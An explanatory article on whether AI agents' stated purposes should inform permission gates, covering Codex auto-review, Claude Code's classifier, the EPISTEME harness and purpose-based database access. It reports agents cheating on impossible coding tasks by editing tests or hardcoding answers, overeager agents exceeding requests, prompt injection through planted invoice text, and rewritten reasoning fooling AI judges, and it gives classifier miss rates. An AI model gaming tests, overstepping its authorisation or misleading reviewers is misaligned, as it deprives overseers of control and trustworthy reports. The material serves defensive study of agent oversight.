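# Checking an AI agent's declared purpose before granting a capability

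## What it means for an agent to declare a purpose

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by using tools. It can search files, run commands, query databases or send messages, and it chooses each step based on the last result. Companies that run agents have to decide which tools an agent may use, and when. Some require the agent to give a reason before it gets a capability, which may be a tool, a permission or a piece of data. That reason is the agent's declared purpose. The people who build these systems disagree about how much weight it deserves. Export control raises a similar problem, because governments allow sensitive goods to go abroad partly on the basis of the buyer's written statement of what the goods are for.

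### The loop and the gate

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. A separate program, the harness, carries out actions such as opening a file or sending an email when the model's output calls for them. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) summarises this division as "The model decides; the harness acts." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines as a structured output that selects a tool and supplies the values the tool needs. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes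 a message to the user instead of another call, which can take hundreds of calls for a single request.

Nothing happens in the outside world until the harness runs a call, so the obvious place for a check is just before then, at a point called the gate. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's choice of a tool is only a proposal, which the surrounding system must still permit or refuse. They want that decision made for each call, because the usual alternative is to give the agent a broad credential at the start and trust whatever it does afterwards. The reviewer is the person, rule set or AI model that decides at the gate.

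In Codex, the reviewer can be a second AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the main agent works inside a sandbox, which sets fixed limits on the files and network addresses it can reach. When the agent wants to cross those limits, the harness sends the request to the reviewer, which approves or denies it and gives a reason. After a denial, the main agent has to find a safer route or ask the user. Its work is interrupted after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer is separate because an agent tuned to finish its task is under pressure to treat the need for approval as another obstacle.

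Most calls never reach a reviewer. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues show 9,280 running inside the sandbox without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer denied seven. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sorts calls similarly in its automatic mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project go straight through, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to an AI classifier. So before an agent declares any purpose, someone has already decided which capabilities need review.

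### A finance agent asks for the customer ledger

Suppose an accountant asks a company's finance agent to check the November invoices against the payments received and list any that don't match. The agent can already look up individual invoices. Partway through the task, it calls a tool that exports the whole customer ledger to a file, including names, addresses, bank details, balances and payment histories. The company requires approval for this tool, so the harness holds the call. The call includes a declared purpose, "to reconcile November invoices".

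At a minimum, the reviewer gets the name of the tool, the values the agent filled in (a date range, say, or no date range) and the credential the agent is using. What else it gets depends on the design. The Codex reviewer also gets the user's messages, the agent's visible progress notes, and relevant earlier tool calls and their outputs. Anthropic's classifier gets the user's messages and the bare tool calls. The harness strips out the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to its calls and everything the tools returned, so the words "to reconcile November invoices" would never reach the reviewer. The harness that Bobadilla and colleagues built, by contrast, rejects any shell command that lacks a declared type of action and a reason at least 20 characters long. The finance agent's statement is 30 characters long and would pass, but that check only establishes that the agent filled in the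 required fields. *The Claws in Plain Sight* distinguishes between a call that fits the tool's required format and a call that is permissible for the given task, purpose and destination.

None of these designs puts the origin of the request in front of the reviewer. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each could lie behind the same call and the same sentence:

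- The agent is overeager. It is trying to reconcile the invoices, and taking the whole ledger is quicker than looking up the records one at a time.
- It has made an honest mistake, and the model has treated the tool as one that exports November only.
- Someone has planted an instruction in a supplier's invoice, and the agent is now following it. This is prompt injection.
- The model is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not then seeing this in practice, though it tests each model for it.

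Some of the evidence that would distinguish these cases exists, but only the main agent has access to it. Codex withholds the model's hidden reasoning from the reviewer, and Claude Code withholds the invoice with the planted text. Anthropic accepts this loss of evidence, reasoning that a reviewer that never reads hostile text cannot be manipulated by it. Other evidence does not exist yet because it concerns what the agent will do with the file.

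If the reviewer approves, the harness runs the export and reports the result to the model. Every later step can then use the ledger. Opening, copying or summarising the file may count as routine and pass without review, and an email to an outside address may or may not. One threat Surapani and colleagues consider is an agent combining a permitted read with a tool that can transmit data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the wider point that one action can affect multiple tools, other agents and external services, so a restriction agreed at one gate has to hold at all of them.

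How long a permission lasts also matters, because a standing permission would let the finance agent export the ledger again in January without restating its purpose. By contrast, when a Codex user overrules a denial, the approval covers that exact action for one retry.

After the action, the harness writes an effect record, a log of what the action changed, where the agent cannot reach it. Bobadilla and colleagues compare the agent's working files before and after each call and store the differences next to the declaration. Their prototype also cuts the agent off from the network, so the harness can observe every lasting effect. A finance agent that sends email is not confined in this way, and a record of its files would miss whatever it sent out.

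### Truth, justification and later use

People who ask whether a declared purpose is good may mean one of three things, and the finance agent's sentence can be good in one sense but not another.

Someone checking a declared purpose may be asking whether it is true, meaning whether it is the agent's actual reason at the moment of the request. Suppose the agent says it needs a tool for a reconciliation. The statement is true if the reconciliation led the model to make the call, and false if a planted instruction did and the reconciliation is a cover story. The answer is less clear when the harness requires a reason and the model fills the field with whatever usually goes there, which may have little to do with why it chose the tool.

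A reviewer may instead be asking whether the purpose, if true, would justify the capability. Matching November's invoices against November's payments requires those records, but not the bank details of customers who bought nothing that month. An honest agent can therefore fail this test, and a reviewer can apply it without judging the agent's honesty. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asks to see the current period's records with a summary of anomalies, and the agent's credentials allow both reading and bulk export. The paper's system removes the export tool from the list the model can choose from, because the request justifies only reading.

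Finally, they may want to know whether the later use matches the statement. Nobody can determine that before granting the capability. The agent might reconcile the invoices as it said and then, a week later, use the same file to draft a sales mailing, even though its statement was true when it made it. An effect record can help by showing that a file changed or a message went out, but it has limits. Bobadilla and colleagues caution that a mismatch between declared type and effect proves the type false without proving that the agent was cheating.

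Mixing these up leads to bad approval decisions. Suppose a reviewer reads "to reconcile November invoices" and approves the request because reconciling invoices is what a finance agent should be doing. The reviewer has judged that the purpose is acceptable, but hasn't established whether it is the agent's real purpose or whether it requires access to the whole ledger.

### Whose purpose

Different parties can also have different purposes. Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in layers of authority, with the human user first, followed by the operator (the organisation that configures the agent and sets its policies), the main agent, any sub-agents it creates, and the tools. The accountant's purpose is to find unmatched invoices. The company may have installed the export tool for the annual audit, and its rules may forbid bulk exports for anything else. As far as a gate can determine,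 the agent's purpose is the sentence the agent supplied. That sentence may state the accountant's purpose accurately, stretch it or replace it, and even an accurate statement may describe something the company's rules forbid.

Ordinary credentials do not identify an agent's purpose. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission label such as "email.send" does not specify the task, the recipient or the person the agent is acting for. The purpose has to come from another source, and the agent is the most convenient one because it is already making the request.

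Zhu and Wang start from the user and avoid guessing at anyone's state of mind. They distinguish the request as the user typed it (expressed intent), the system's reading of it (inferred intent) and the part of that reading which the operator's standing policy allows (authorised intent). In their scheme, a user's request can narrow what the agent may do but not widen it.

If the finance agent delegates the job to a sub-agent with the order "export the ledger and match the payments", that order appears in the sub-agent's record where a user's message would normally be. Anthropic found that this makes tasks inside a sub-agent look fully authorised. Its classifier therefore checks the order at the handover, when it is still clear that the order came from the main agent.

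### The counterpart in export control

Governments face much the same decision when they license the export of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An end-use certificate is a signed statement by the buyer saying who will use the goods, for what, and that the buyer will not pass them on without permission. *Strengthening End Use/r Control Systems to Prevent Arms Diversion* (2017), a study by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, compared five sets of guidelines for such documents and found that all five include an assurance that only the declared user will use the goods, and only for the declared use. The Danish Business Authority's *End-Use Certificate for Dual-Use Item* (2023) adds a promise not to re-export to third countries without Danish consent. In Britain, under the government's *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance*, an authorised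 official of the end user signs the form and the exporter submits it with the licence application. A pre-licence check is an inspection of the buyer before the government approves the export. A post-shipment verification is a visit after delivery to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as declared. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) calls both "end-use checks". Diversion is the movement of goods to a user or use other than the declared one, though an expert paper from the United Nations (2020) notes that no definition is universally agreed. Granting a capability to an agent is similar because it also means releasing something dual-use on a promise about how it will be used. A ledger export is equally useful for reconciliation and for fraud, and the requester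 is best placed to know which it will be used for.

### Four positions

People hold four main views about what to do with the finance agent's sentence. The first is to require it and record it, as Bobadilla and colleagues do, so that somebody can later compare it with what the agent did. The second is to ignore it and judge the action against what the user asked for, as Anthropic's classifier does, because an agent that can explain itself can also talk a reviewer into a mistake. The third, held by Zhu and Wang, is to take the purpose from the person who set the task and limit the agent's proposals to what that person's request supports. The fourth is to treat the sentence as an end-use certificate, which means accepting it as a condition of the grant, investigating whoever makes it, inspecting afterwards and penalising diversion.

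Three questions of fact divide them:

- Do AI agents state their reasons truthfully? If they mostly do, recording the reasons is cheap and informative. Taking the purpose from the user makes the answer matter much less, though the system then has to read the user's request correctly.
- Can a reviewer recognise a false purpose before granting access? The case for ignoring the statement is strongest if reviewers cannot, and if a plausible sentence makes their judgement worse.
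- Do later checks and penalties keep declarations honest? The certificate approach depends on this more than the others do, since a promise about future use means little if nobody looks or if nothing follows when they find a breach.

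## The case for requiring a stated purpose

One reason to make an agent state its purpose is that a tool call reveals little about why the agent made it. Bobadilla and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to make a failing set of tests pass. The agent runs a one-line command that comments out line 22 of the test file, so that it no longer runs, and then reruns the tests. It may be checking whether line 22 causes the failure, or it may be disabling a check that its code can't pass. The command and the change to the file are the same in both cases.

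Ordinary security logs have the same gap. OpenAI (2026), in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, notes that they mostly record what happened, such as a file changing or a program trying to connect to the network, so the security team has to work out why. When an alert concerns Codex, an AI system at OpenAI looks up the user's original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions. It uses them to help the team separate expected behaviour and benign mistakes from activity that needs attention. A reason attached to each call would provide some of that context at the gate, before the call runs.

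The timing of the reason also matters, because an agent that explains itself after acting can fit the explanation to the result. If the harness won't run a call without a reason, the agent has to settle on one before it knows the result, and the harness can store it where the agent can't revise it. If the finance agent later claims that it exported the ledger for the annual audit, a reviewer can compare that claim with the reason on file, "to reconcile November invoices".

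A stored reason also gives an auditor something to test. An auditor who has only a record of the export must consider every purpose a finance agent might have. With a declared purpose, they can check whether the agent went on to match November's invoices and whether it needed the whole ledger to do so. This can work even when agents are dishonest, as long as their statements and actions disagree often enough for somebody to notice.

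### Databases that asked for a purpose

Database researchers worked on this problem two decades ago, with human employees instead of AI agents. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed a database that stores each person's data alongside the purposes they have consented to. Anyone who queries the database has to attach a purpose to the query. The paper's example is an online bookseller with a dishonest customer service employee, Mallory.

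Before running a query, the database checks whether the staff member or program making it may query for the stated purpose and read the requested fields. If Mallory labels a query "purchase" and asks for credit card numbers, the database refuses, because only the program that charges customers may read card numbers for that purpose. While a query runs, the database hides the records of customers who haven't consented to its purpose. A query labelled "recommendations" can read Bob's past orders, because he agreed to that use, but not Alice's, because she agreed only to the processing of her purchase.

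Mallory then tries to steal the email addresses of all registered customers. Neither check prevents this, because customer service staff regularly read email addresses to answer questions about orders. So before returning any results, the database compares the query with earlier ones made by the same kind of user for the same purpose. Customer service might normally look only at customers with unfulfilled orders, and at fewer than 1,000 records a day. Mallory's query breaks both patterns, so the database flags it.

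In this design, a stated purpose is useful even when it is false. Whichever purpose Mallory picks, the database returns only the fields and records allowed for it and compares the query with normal behaviour for that purpose. A company could apply the same checks to its finance agent. If the company allowed only invoice numbers, amounts and payment references for "reconciliation", an export that also included home addresses would fail, whether or not reconciliation was the agent's real purpose.

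Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, considered three ways to determine the purpose of a request. Users could state a purpose with each request, the company could register each application with a fixed purpose, or the system could infer the purpose from the user's job, the application and the time of day. They warned that the first method "requires complete trust on the users", but it was simple to build, and they adopted it. They extended SQL, the standard language for database queries, so that a user could write "SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing".

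They also arranged purposes in a tree, with general purposes above specific ones, and gave each piece of data a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. Permission for a purpose covers everything below it in the tree. A prohibition covers everything above and below it, and overrides any permission. If a customer forbids third-party marketing, for example, the database also refuses a query "for marketing", since the broader label could include the forbidden use. A vague declaration therefore gets the user less access than a precise one. An agent gate could borrow this rule, because an agent required to give a reason can easily give a general one.

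A year later, *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) added a check on the person stating the purpose. The company authorises each role for certain purposes, and the database rejects any purpose that the user's role doesn't cover. The company can also attach conditions, for example by authorising the purpose "service update" only for members of the email marketing team who send out such updates, or only during business hours.

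Checking a user's role shows only that the user is entitled to the stated purpose. A customer service employee who is entitled to claim the purpose "purchase" can claim it while stealing email addresses. Reconciling invoices is part of a finance agent's role, so the check would accept that purpose every time.

### Purpose as part of a plan

All of these systems treat a purpose as a label with no defined meaning. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) calls this lack of meaning one of the most serious problems with purpose-based rules. A program can check whether two labels match, but it can't tell from a label whether a particular action serves the purpose.

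*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan that best serves that purpose. Its main example is a physician who takes a patient's X-ray at a hospital and sends it for specialist analysis to a private practice that the physician owns. The referral might be for treatment or for profit. A physician planning only for treatment would send the X-ray if it were unclear, but not if it already made the problem clear, because the analysis would then add nothing to the diagnosis. When the X-ray is unclear, the referral counts as treatment even if the specialist fails to reach a diagnosis.

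The formal version uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function r. For a given purpose, r(s, a) is a number for how far action a advances the purpose in state s. A plan picks an action for every state, and its value is the expected total of

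r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards worth less. A plan is optimal if, from every state, no other plan has a higher value. Discounting rules out pointless steps that delay a reward, but not pointless steps after the last reward, which delay nothing. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called "Stop" and exclude any optimal plan that continues when an equally good plan stops.

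Suppose that for the finance agent, matching the invoices is worth 10, every other action is worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent has already looked up all the November records, it can match them at once, for a value of 10. Exporting the ledger first would delay the match by a step and reduce the value to 9. An agent planning only for the reconciliation wouldn't export the ledger first, so an auditor who finds that export in the log can reject the declared purpose.

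Now suppose the agent still has five records to look up. Looking them up one by one and then matching has a value of 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. Exporting the ledger and then matching still has a value of 9. The export is now part of the best plan, so under the definition it counts as being for the reconciliation, even when an overeager agent takes the whole ledger because that is quicker. The reward measures only progress on the reconciliation, so exposing every customer's bank details doesn't lower the plan's value. A company concerned about that exposure needs a separate rule, such as the list of permitted fields in Agrawal and colleagues' database.

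The result also depends on which other tools the agent has. Suppose the agent could export November's records alone, and removing the other months from a full export took an extra step. The narrow export would then be worth 9 and the full one 8.1, so the full export would no longer fit the declared purpose. Giving agents narrow tools therefore makes their declarations easier to test.

An auditor sees the agent's log but not its plan. Tschantz and colleagues therefore work out every sequence of actions that someone planning only for the declared purpose might have taken, and check whether the logged sequence is one of them. If it isn't, the declaration is false. If it is, the audit is inconclusive, because an agent whose real task was to get the bank details, and which reconciled the invoices as cover, would leave the same log as an honest one. They call this "tenable deniability", and consider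 it practically impossible to prove that someone acted only for a permitted purpose. They think this matters little, since a person who passes the audit has at least done what an honest person would have done. This is less reassuring in the case of the finance agent, which still has the exported file and could use it after the audited log ends.

Tschantz and colleagues also surveyed 187 people to see whether their definition matches the ordinary meaning of "purpose". The survey described a case worker at a hospital that lets staff share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for treatment. When the worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the worker had obeyed the policy. When the worker planned only to save the hospital money and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the worker had broken it. Most respondents judged purpose by the plan rather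 than the outcome, although the questions described the plan explicitly, which may have prompted people to think about plans. This supports asking the agent for its purpose, since its effects are only indirect evidence of its plan.

Few companies could run this kind of audit on a working agent. The auditor needs a model of everything the agent could have done, and the calculation grows quickly. In tests by Tschantz and colleagues, on a small laptop of the time, a single audit took up to 27 seconds with 1,088 states and up to 70 minutes with 16,250. An agent that can run any command has far more options than that. The method also assumes a perfect planner, which the researchers admit is an unrealistic standard for people. A language model that pursued its stated purpose inefficiently would fail the audit. Current agent systems use simpler checks.

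### The justification field in Codex

By default, Codex works in a sandbox without network access and can edit files only in its working folder and temporary directories. To run a command outside the sandbox, the model adds to its tool call a request for wider permissions and a justification, which Codex's standing instructions limit to one short sentence. The request goes to the user or, if the user has turned on auto-review, to the reviewing agent.

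OpenAI built auto-review because asking a person to approve every request was causing problems. Trębacz and colleagues found that users who tired of requests switched to a mode with no sandbox, or wrote rules so broad that they removed most of the protection. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command that began with "python". Others approved commands without fully understanding what they would do, and a stated purpose is of little use if the reviewer has stopped reading requests.

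Besides reading the request and the conversation, the reviewing agent can run read-only checks, though according to OpenAI it rarely does. It treats the main agent's words with some suspicion. An early version of its instructions told it to treat the conversation, the proposed action and the results of earlier calls as untrusted evidence, and to prefer concrete evidence to guesswork. Cunningham's (2026) *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, a set of changes to the Codex code, keeps the agent's account separate from what the system observed. If the sandbox or the network has already blocked a command, the harness gives the reviewer that fact as the reason for a retry, but it doesn't pass on the agent's justification in the same way.

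The agent's justification can help the reviewer understand a request, but it cannot authorise anything, because authority has to come from the user. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer considers how risky the action is and how clearly the user authorised it. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions can go ahead only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids them. The reviewer always denies critical-risk actions.

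If the finance agent ran under this system, the reviewer could check that "to reconcile November invoices" matches the accountant's message. It could also see from earlier tool calls whether the agent already had the records it needed. It might still approve the export, because the policy focuses on sending data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security and destroying data. Copying a ledger to another file inside the company might count as low risk, even if the task required only a small part of it.

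When the reviewer refuses, the harness instructs the main agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. After the seven refusals in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. If the reviewer fails or returns an answer the harness can't interpret, the action doesn't run. When a user overrules a refusal, the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

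Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than without it. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. The figure therefore measures agreement with users, including any who hadn't understood what they were approving.

The safety tests used artificial cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt-injection attacks fell to 90.2% when the tests included attacks that deleted or altered data, although the researchers judged most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

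These results are for a reviewer that had all of its evidence, so they don't show how much the justification contributed. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer wouldn't see it. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its own classifier reads a request, for reasons that are part of the case against relying on them.

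### EPISTEME and the comparison with effects

In Codex, the justification informs a decision before the action. EPISTEME, a harness that Bobadilla and colleagues built at KTH in Stockholm, also compares the declaration afterwards with what the action did. The model declares each shell command to be one of seven types, and the harness can prove some of these declarations false from the command's effects.

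| Declared type | Meaning | Effects that prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| collect-info | Read-only observation | Any file changed |
| test-hypothesis | An experiment to confirm or refute a belief | Any file changed |
| verify | Repeating a known check on finished work | Any file changed |
| setup | Preparing the environment | None described |
| change-state | A lasting change that is part of the result | None described |
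| revert | Undoing an earlier change | It touched a file that no earlier change-state call had changed |
| cleanup | Removing the agent's temporary files | It created or modified a file, or deleted one the agent had not made |

The reason is free text of at least 20 characters and should state the intent behind the call, not describe the action. When the harness rejects a declaration, it returns an error to the model and records the failed attempt.

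After each command, the harness checks whether the file changes contradict the declared type. It also warns when a command declared read-only contains an operation that normally changes files, and it flags any change to files the operator has protected, such as tests. If the agent in the example of line 22 had declared its command an experiment, the harness would have recorded all three findings, because the agent used an editing command under a read-only type and changed a protected file.

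EPISTEME has two modes. In monitor mode, it rejects incomplete declarations but runs everything else and records its findings. Guardrail mode also refuses a command that the model has declared read-only if the command's text contains an operation that changes files. This check can miss changes, since a Python script can alter a file without the command's text showing it. Checking the declaration against the command's effects is more reliable, but the harness can do this only after the command has run. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest that a stricter harness could then stop the agent or undo the change.

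The declared type doesn't show whether the finance agent needed to export the whole ledger. Because the export creates a file, the harness would record a contradiction if the agent declared it as collect-info, even though the agent was collecting information in the ordinary sense, but would find nothing wrong with setup. Only the written reason addresses whether the agent needed the whole ledger, and the harness checks only its length.

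Bobadilla and colleagues tested EPISTEME on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Each task describes a function to write and includes tests that contradict the description. In half of the tasks, one test requires a wrong answer, and in the other half, two tests require different answers for the same input. The agent should report the faulty test. It can cheat by altering the tests or by writing code specially to satisfy them, such as code that returns the expected answer for one particular input. A program can detect both kinds of cheating, so the researchers knew which runs involved cheating without relying on anyone's judgement.

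Two models with publicly available weights, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, each attempted all 206 tasks. Of the 412 runs, 400 finished, and 49 of those involved cheating. Two people read the reasons the models gave for the calls that carried out the cheating, without knowing which model had written them or what the harness had found. They concluded that the reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 of the 49 runs (90%), including 30 of Mistral's 31 and 14 of Qwen's 18. One model wrote that it was inserting "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

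Comparing declarations with effects found much less. The effects contradicted the declared type in only three runs, in which the agent had used a shell command to edit the tests and declared the command read-only or a revert. The stated reasons had already disclosed the cheating in all three. Bobadilla and colleagues describe this comparison as the core value of their design, but in their experiment the benefit came from models writing down what they were doing. The experiment is good evidence that a stated reason gives a reviewer useful context, but much weaker evidence that checking declarations against effects will catch an agent that conceals its cheating.

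One cause is how EPISTEME handles file edits. The models mostly changed code with a dedicated editing tool, which requires a reason but no type. The harness automatically labels every such edit change-state, so the model makes no claim about its type that the edit's effects could contradict. In 33 of the 49 runs, the models cheated by tailoring their code to the faulty tests, always through the editing tool.

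Bobadilla and colleagues note that the harness could also require a type for file edits. That would expose an agent that passed off a lasting edit as an experiment, but not one that wrote the expected answers into its code and declared a lasting change, because that declaration would be true. The seven types describe only the kind of action, and an honest change and a dishonest one can have the same type.

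In three of the five runs where the reasons didn't disclose the cheating, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that described the problem but not the edit it was about to make, such as the true statement "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." In the other two runs, the agent changed its code and gave only a general reason. Requiring a minimum length doesn't prevent either kind of omission.

The models were also not penalized for being candid. The harness ran in monitor mode throughout, so it never showed its findings to the agents or refused a command because an agent admitted to cheating. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the models would be as candid if admissions led to refusals. It also had no comparison runs without the requirement, which leaves open whether having to give a reason made the models cheat more or less often.

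The 90% figure applies to runs the researchers already knew involved cheating, and the two readers looked only at the reasons for the calls that carried it out. A company usually wouldn't know which runs or calls to check. The 400 runs contained 6,998 tool calls, and a reviewer without that knowledge would have to pick out the incriminating reasons from all the others. Bobadilla and colleagues didn't measure how often a reviewer would find them, or how often an innocent reason would look like an admission.

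## The case for judging the action and ignoring the agent's reason

The models in the EPISTEME experiment could admit to cheating without penalty, but a working gate can deny an agent a capability because it gave an honest reason. A false reason is as easy to write as a true one. A language model can produce "to reconcile November invoices" whether it is reconciling invoices or following an instruction planted in one of them. Because developers train agents to finish tasks, training may also favour whichever reason gets the call approved.

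Suppose a reviewer would refuse the ledger export without a stated reason but approve it with one. The agent could then obtain every customer's bank details just by giving a reason, and whoever planted the instruction could have supplied the reason too. If the reviewer would approve the export either way, the reason makes no difference. A reviewer can safely rely on a reason only when it counts against the request, as an admission does, and an agent trained under this kind of review may learn to leave admissions out.

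A reviewer who reads the agent's reason can also be misled by it. Anthropic worries about statements such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", which sound like findings but may be guesses. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much such statements can affect AI models that judge other agents' work. It used 800 recorded runs of agents doing tasks on websites, and rewrote the agents' reasoning while leaving their actions and the screenshots unchanged. In one run, an agent booking a hotel from 30 March clicked on 31 March instead. The judging model failed the original run, but passed it when the rewritten reasoning claimed that the site had confirmed the correct date.

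Two of the nine judging models, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, passed failed runs 20 to 30 percentage points more often when the agent's reasoning described invented progress. A warning not to trust the reasoning reduced the increase for GPT-4o from 27 points to 18. Only the reasoning had been changed, so withholding it would have removed the effect entirely. However, the judges were marking finished work, and the researchers had written the misleading accounts. The experiment shows that a persuasive account can mislead an AI reviewer, but it doesn't measure how often agents requesting a capability produce one.

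### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, when users were approving 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and some had turned the prompts off. It became the default on several plans in August. By November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which the harness deals with each call:

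1. The harness applies any rules that the user or company has written, which can allow a call, refuse it or require a person's approval. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because almost anything could pass through them.
2. It allows calls that only read, and edits to files in the working folder. A few protected files are exceptions, including those that hold Claude Code's own settings.
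3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including the launch of sub-agents.

The classifier is a separate AI model that works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the verdict is to block, the model gets the same material again and reasons through it before making a final decision. This limits the slower, more expensive step to calls that look suspicious.

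At both stages, the classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md. The harness withholds the agent's prose so that the agent can't use it to persuade the classifier. It also withholds tool outputs, because they are the main route for planted instructions. Suppose an agent reads a file telling it to upload passwords to a web address, and then tries to do so. The classifier receives the upload command but not the file, and the user never asked for an upload. A separate program scans tool outputs for planted instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

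The classifier compares each call with a list of forbidden kinds of action, such as destroying files that existed before the session or changing a production system. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. According to Anthropic, no request can lift the rule against sending private data outside the company's trusted systems. The user can lift most other rules by describing the exact action. For example, a user who wants a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, has to ask for "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo".

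If the finance agent ran under auto mode, the classifier would receive the accountant's request to check November's invoices and the agent's call to export the entire ledger. Copying the ledger within the company might not break any default rule. But if the company had listed the ledger as a sensitive data location, the rules would forbid copying data out of it. The accountant's request wouldn't lift that block, because it doesn't mention an export.

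When the classifier blocks a call, the harness tells the agent to find a safer route, as Codex does. In most sessions, the only explanation the agent now gets is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. Anthropic originally ended unattended sessions at that point, since they have no user to ask, but according to its current documentation, the agent now carries on without the blocked action. An agent that keeps trying to get a forbidden result therefore has more attempts than it used to, although the classifier still checks each one.

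### What the classifier misses

When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic reported tests on three sets of tool calls.

| Test set | How Anthropic built it | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls | Employees' real use of Claude Code | Safe calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | Real cases that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
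| 1,000 attempts to leak data | Artificial cases, many of them disguised | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous calls through. The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also includes only overreach that somebody noticed, and actions that nobody noticed may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

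In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier accepted this as consent to a force-push. Seeing the agent's reason would probably not have helped, since an overeager agent is likely to misread the request in the same way and then defend its reading.

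Anthropic also varied what the classifier could read. The classifier caught fewer overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the tool outputs. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This is the most direct evidence that a reviewer does better without the agent's account, but it is weak. Anthropic published no figures for the comparison, and it added the messages and tool outputs together, so either could have caused the decline. The result also may not apply to a one-sentence declaration, which is much shorter than an agent's running commentary.

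Anthropic acknowledges that because this classifier ignores the agent's account, it can't catch agents whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a bad intention. Anthropic regards monitoring an agent's reasoning as a complement to the classifier. A company could similarly record declared purposes for an auditor and withhold them from the reviewer. The auditor would still see admissions like those Bobadilla and colleagues found, and a persuasive statement of purpose couldn't influence the reviewer's decision.

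### Testers and auto mode on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The firm recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

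The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. Neither stopped the remaining 110. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

People can spot threats better when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. Players missed a third of the threats on average. But they knew the game was testing them, and about 34% of the commands were threats. In ordinary work nearly all commands are harmless, so a tester who has just approved dozens has little reason to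 study the next one.

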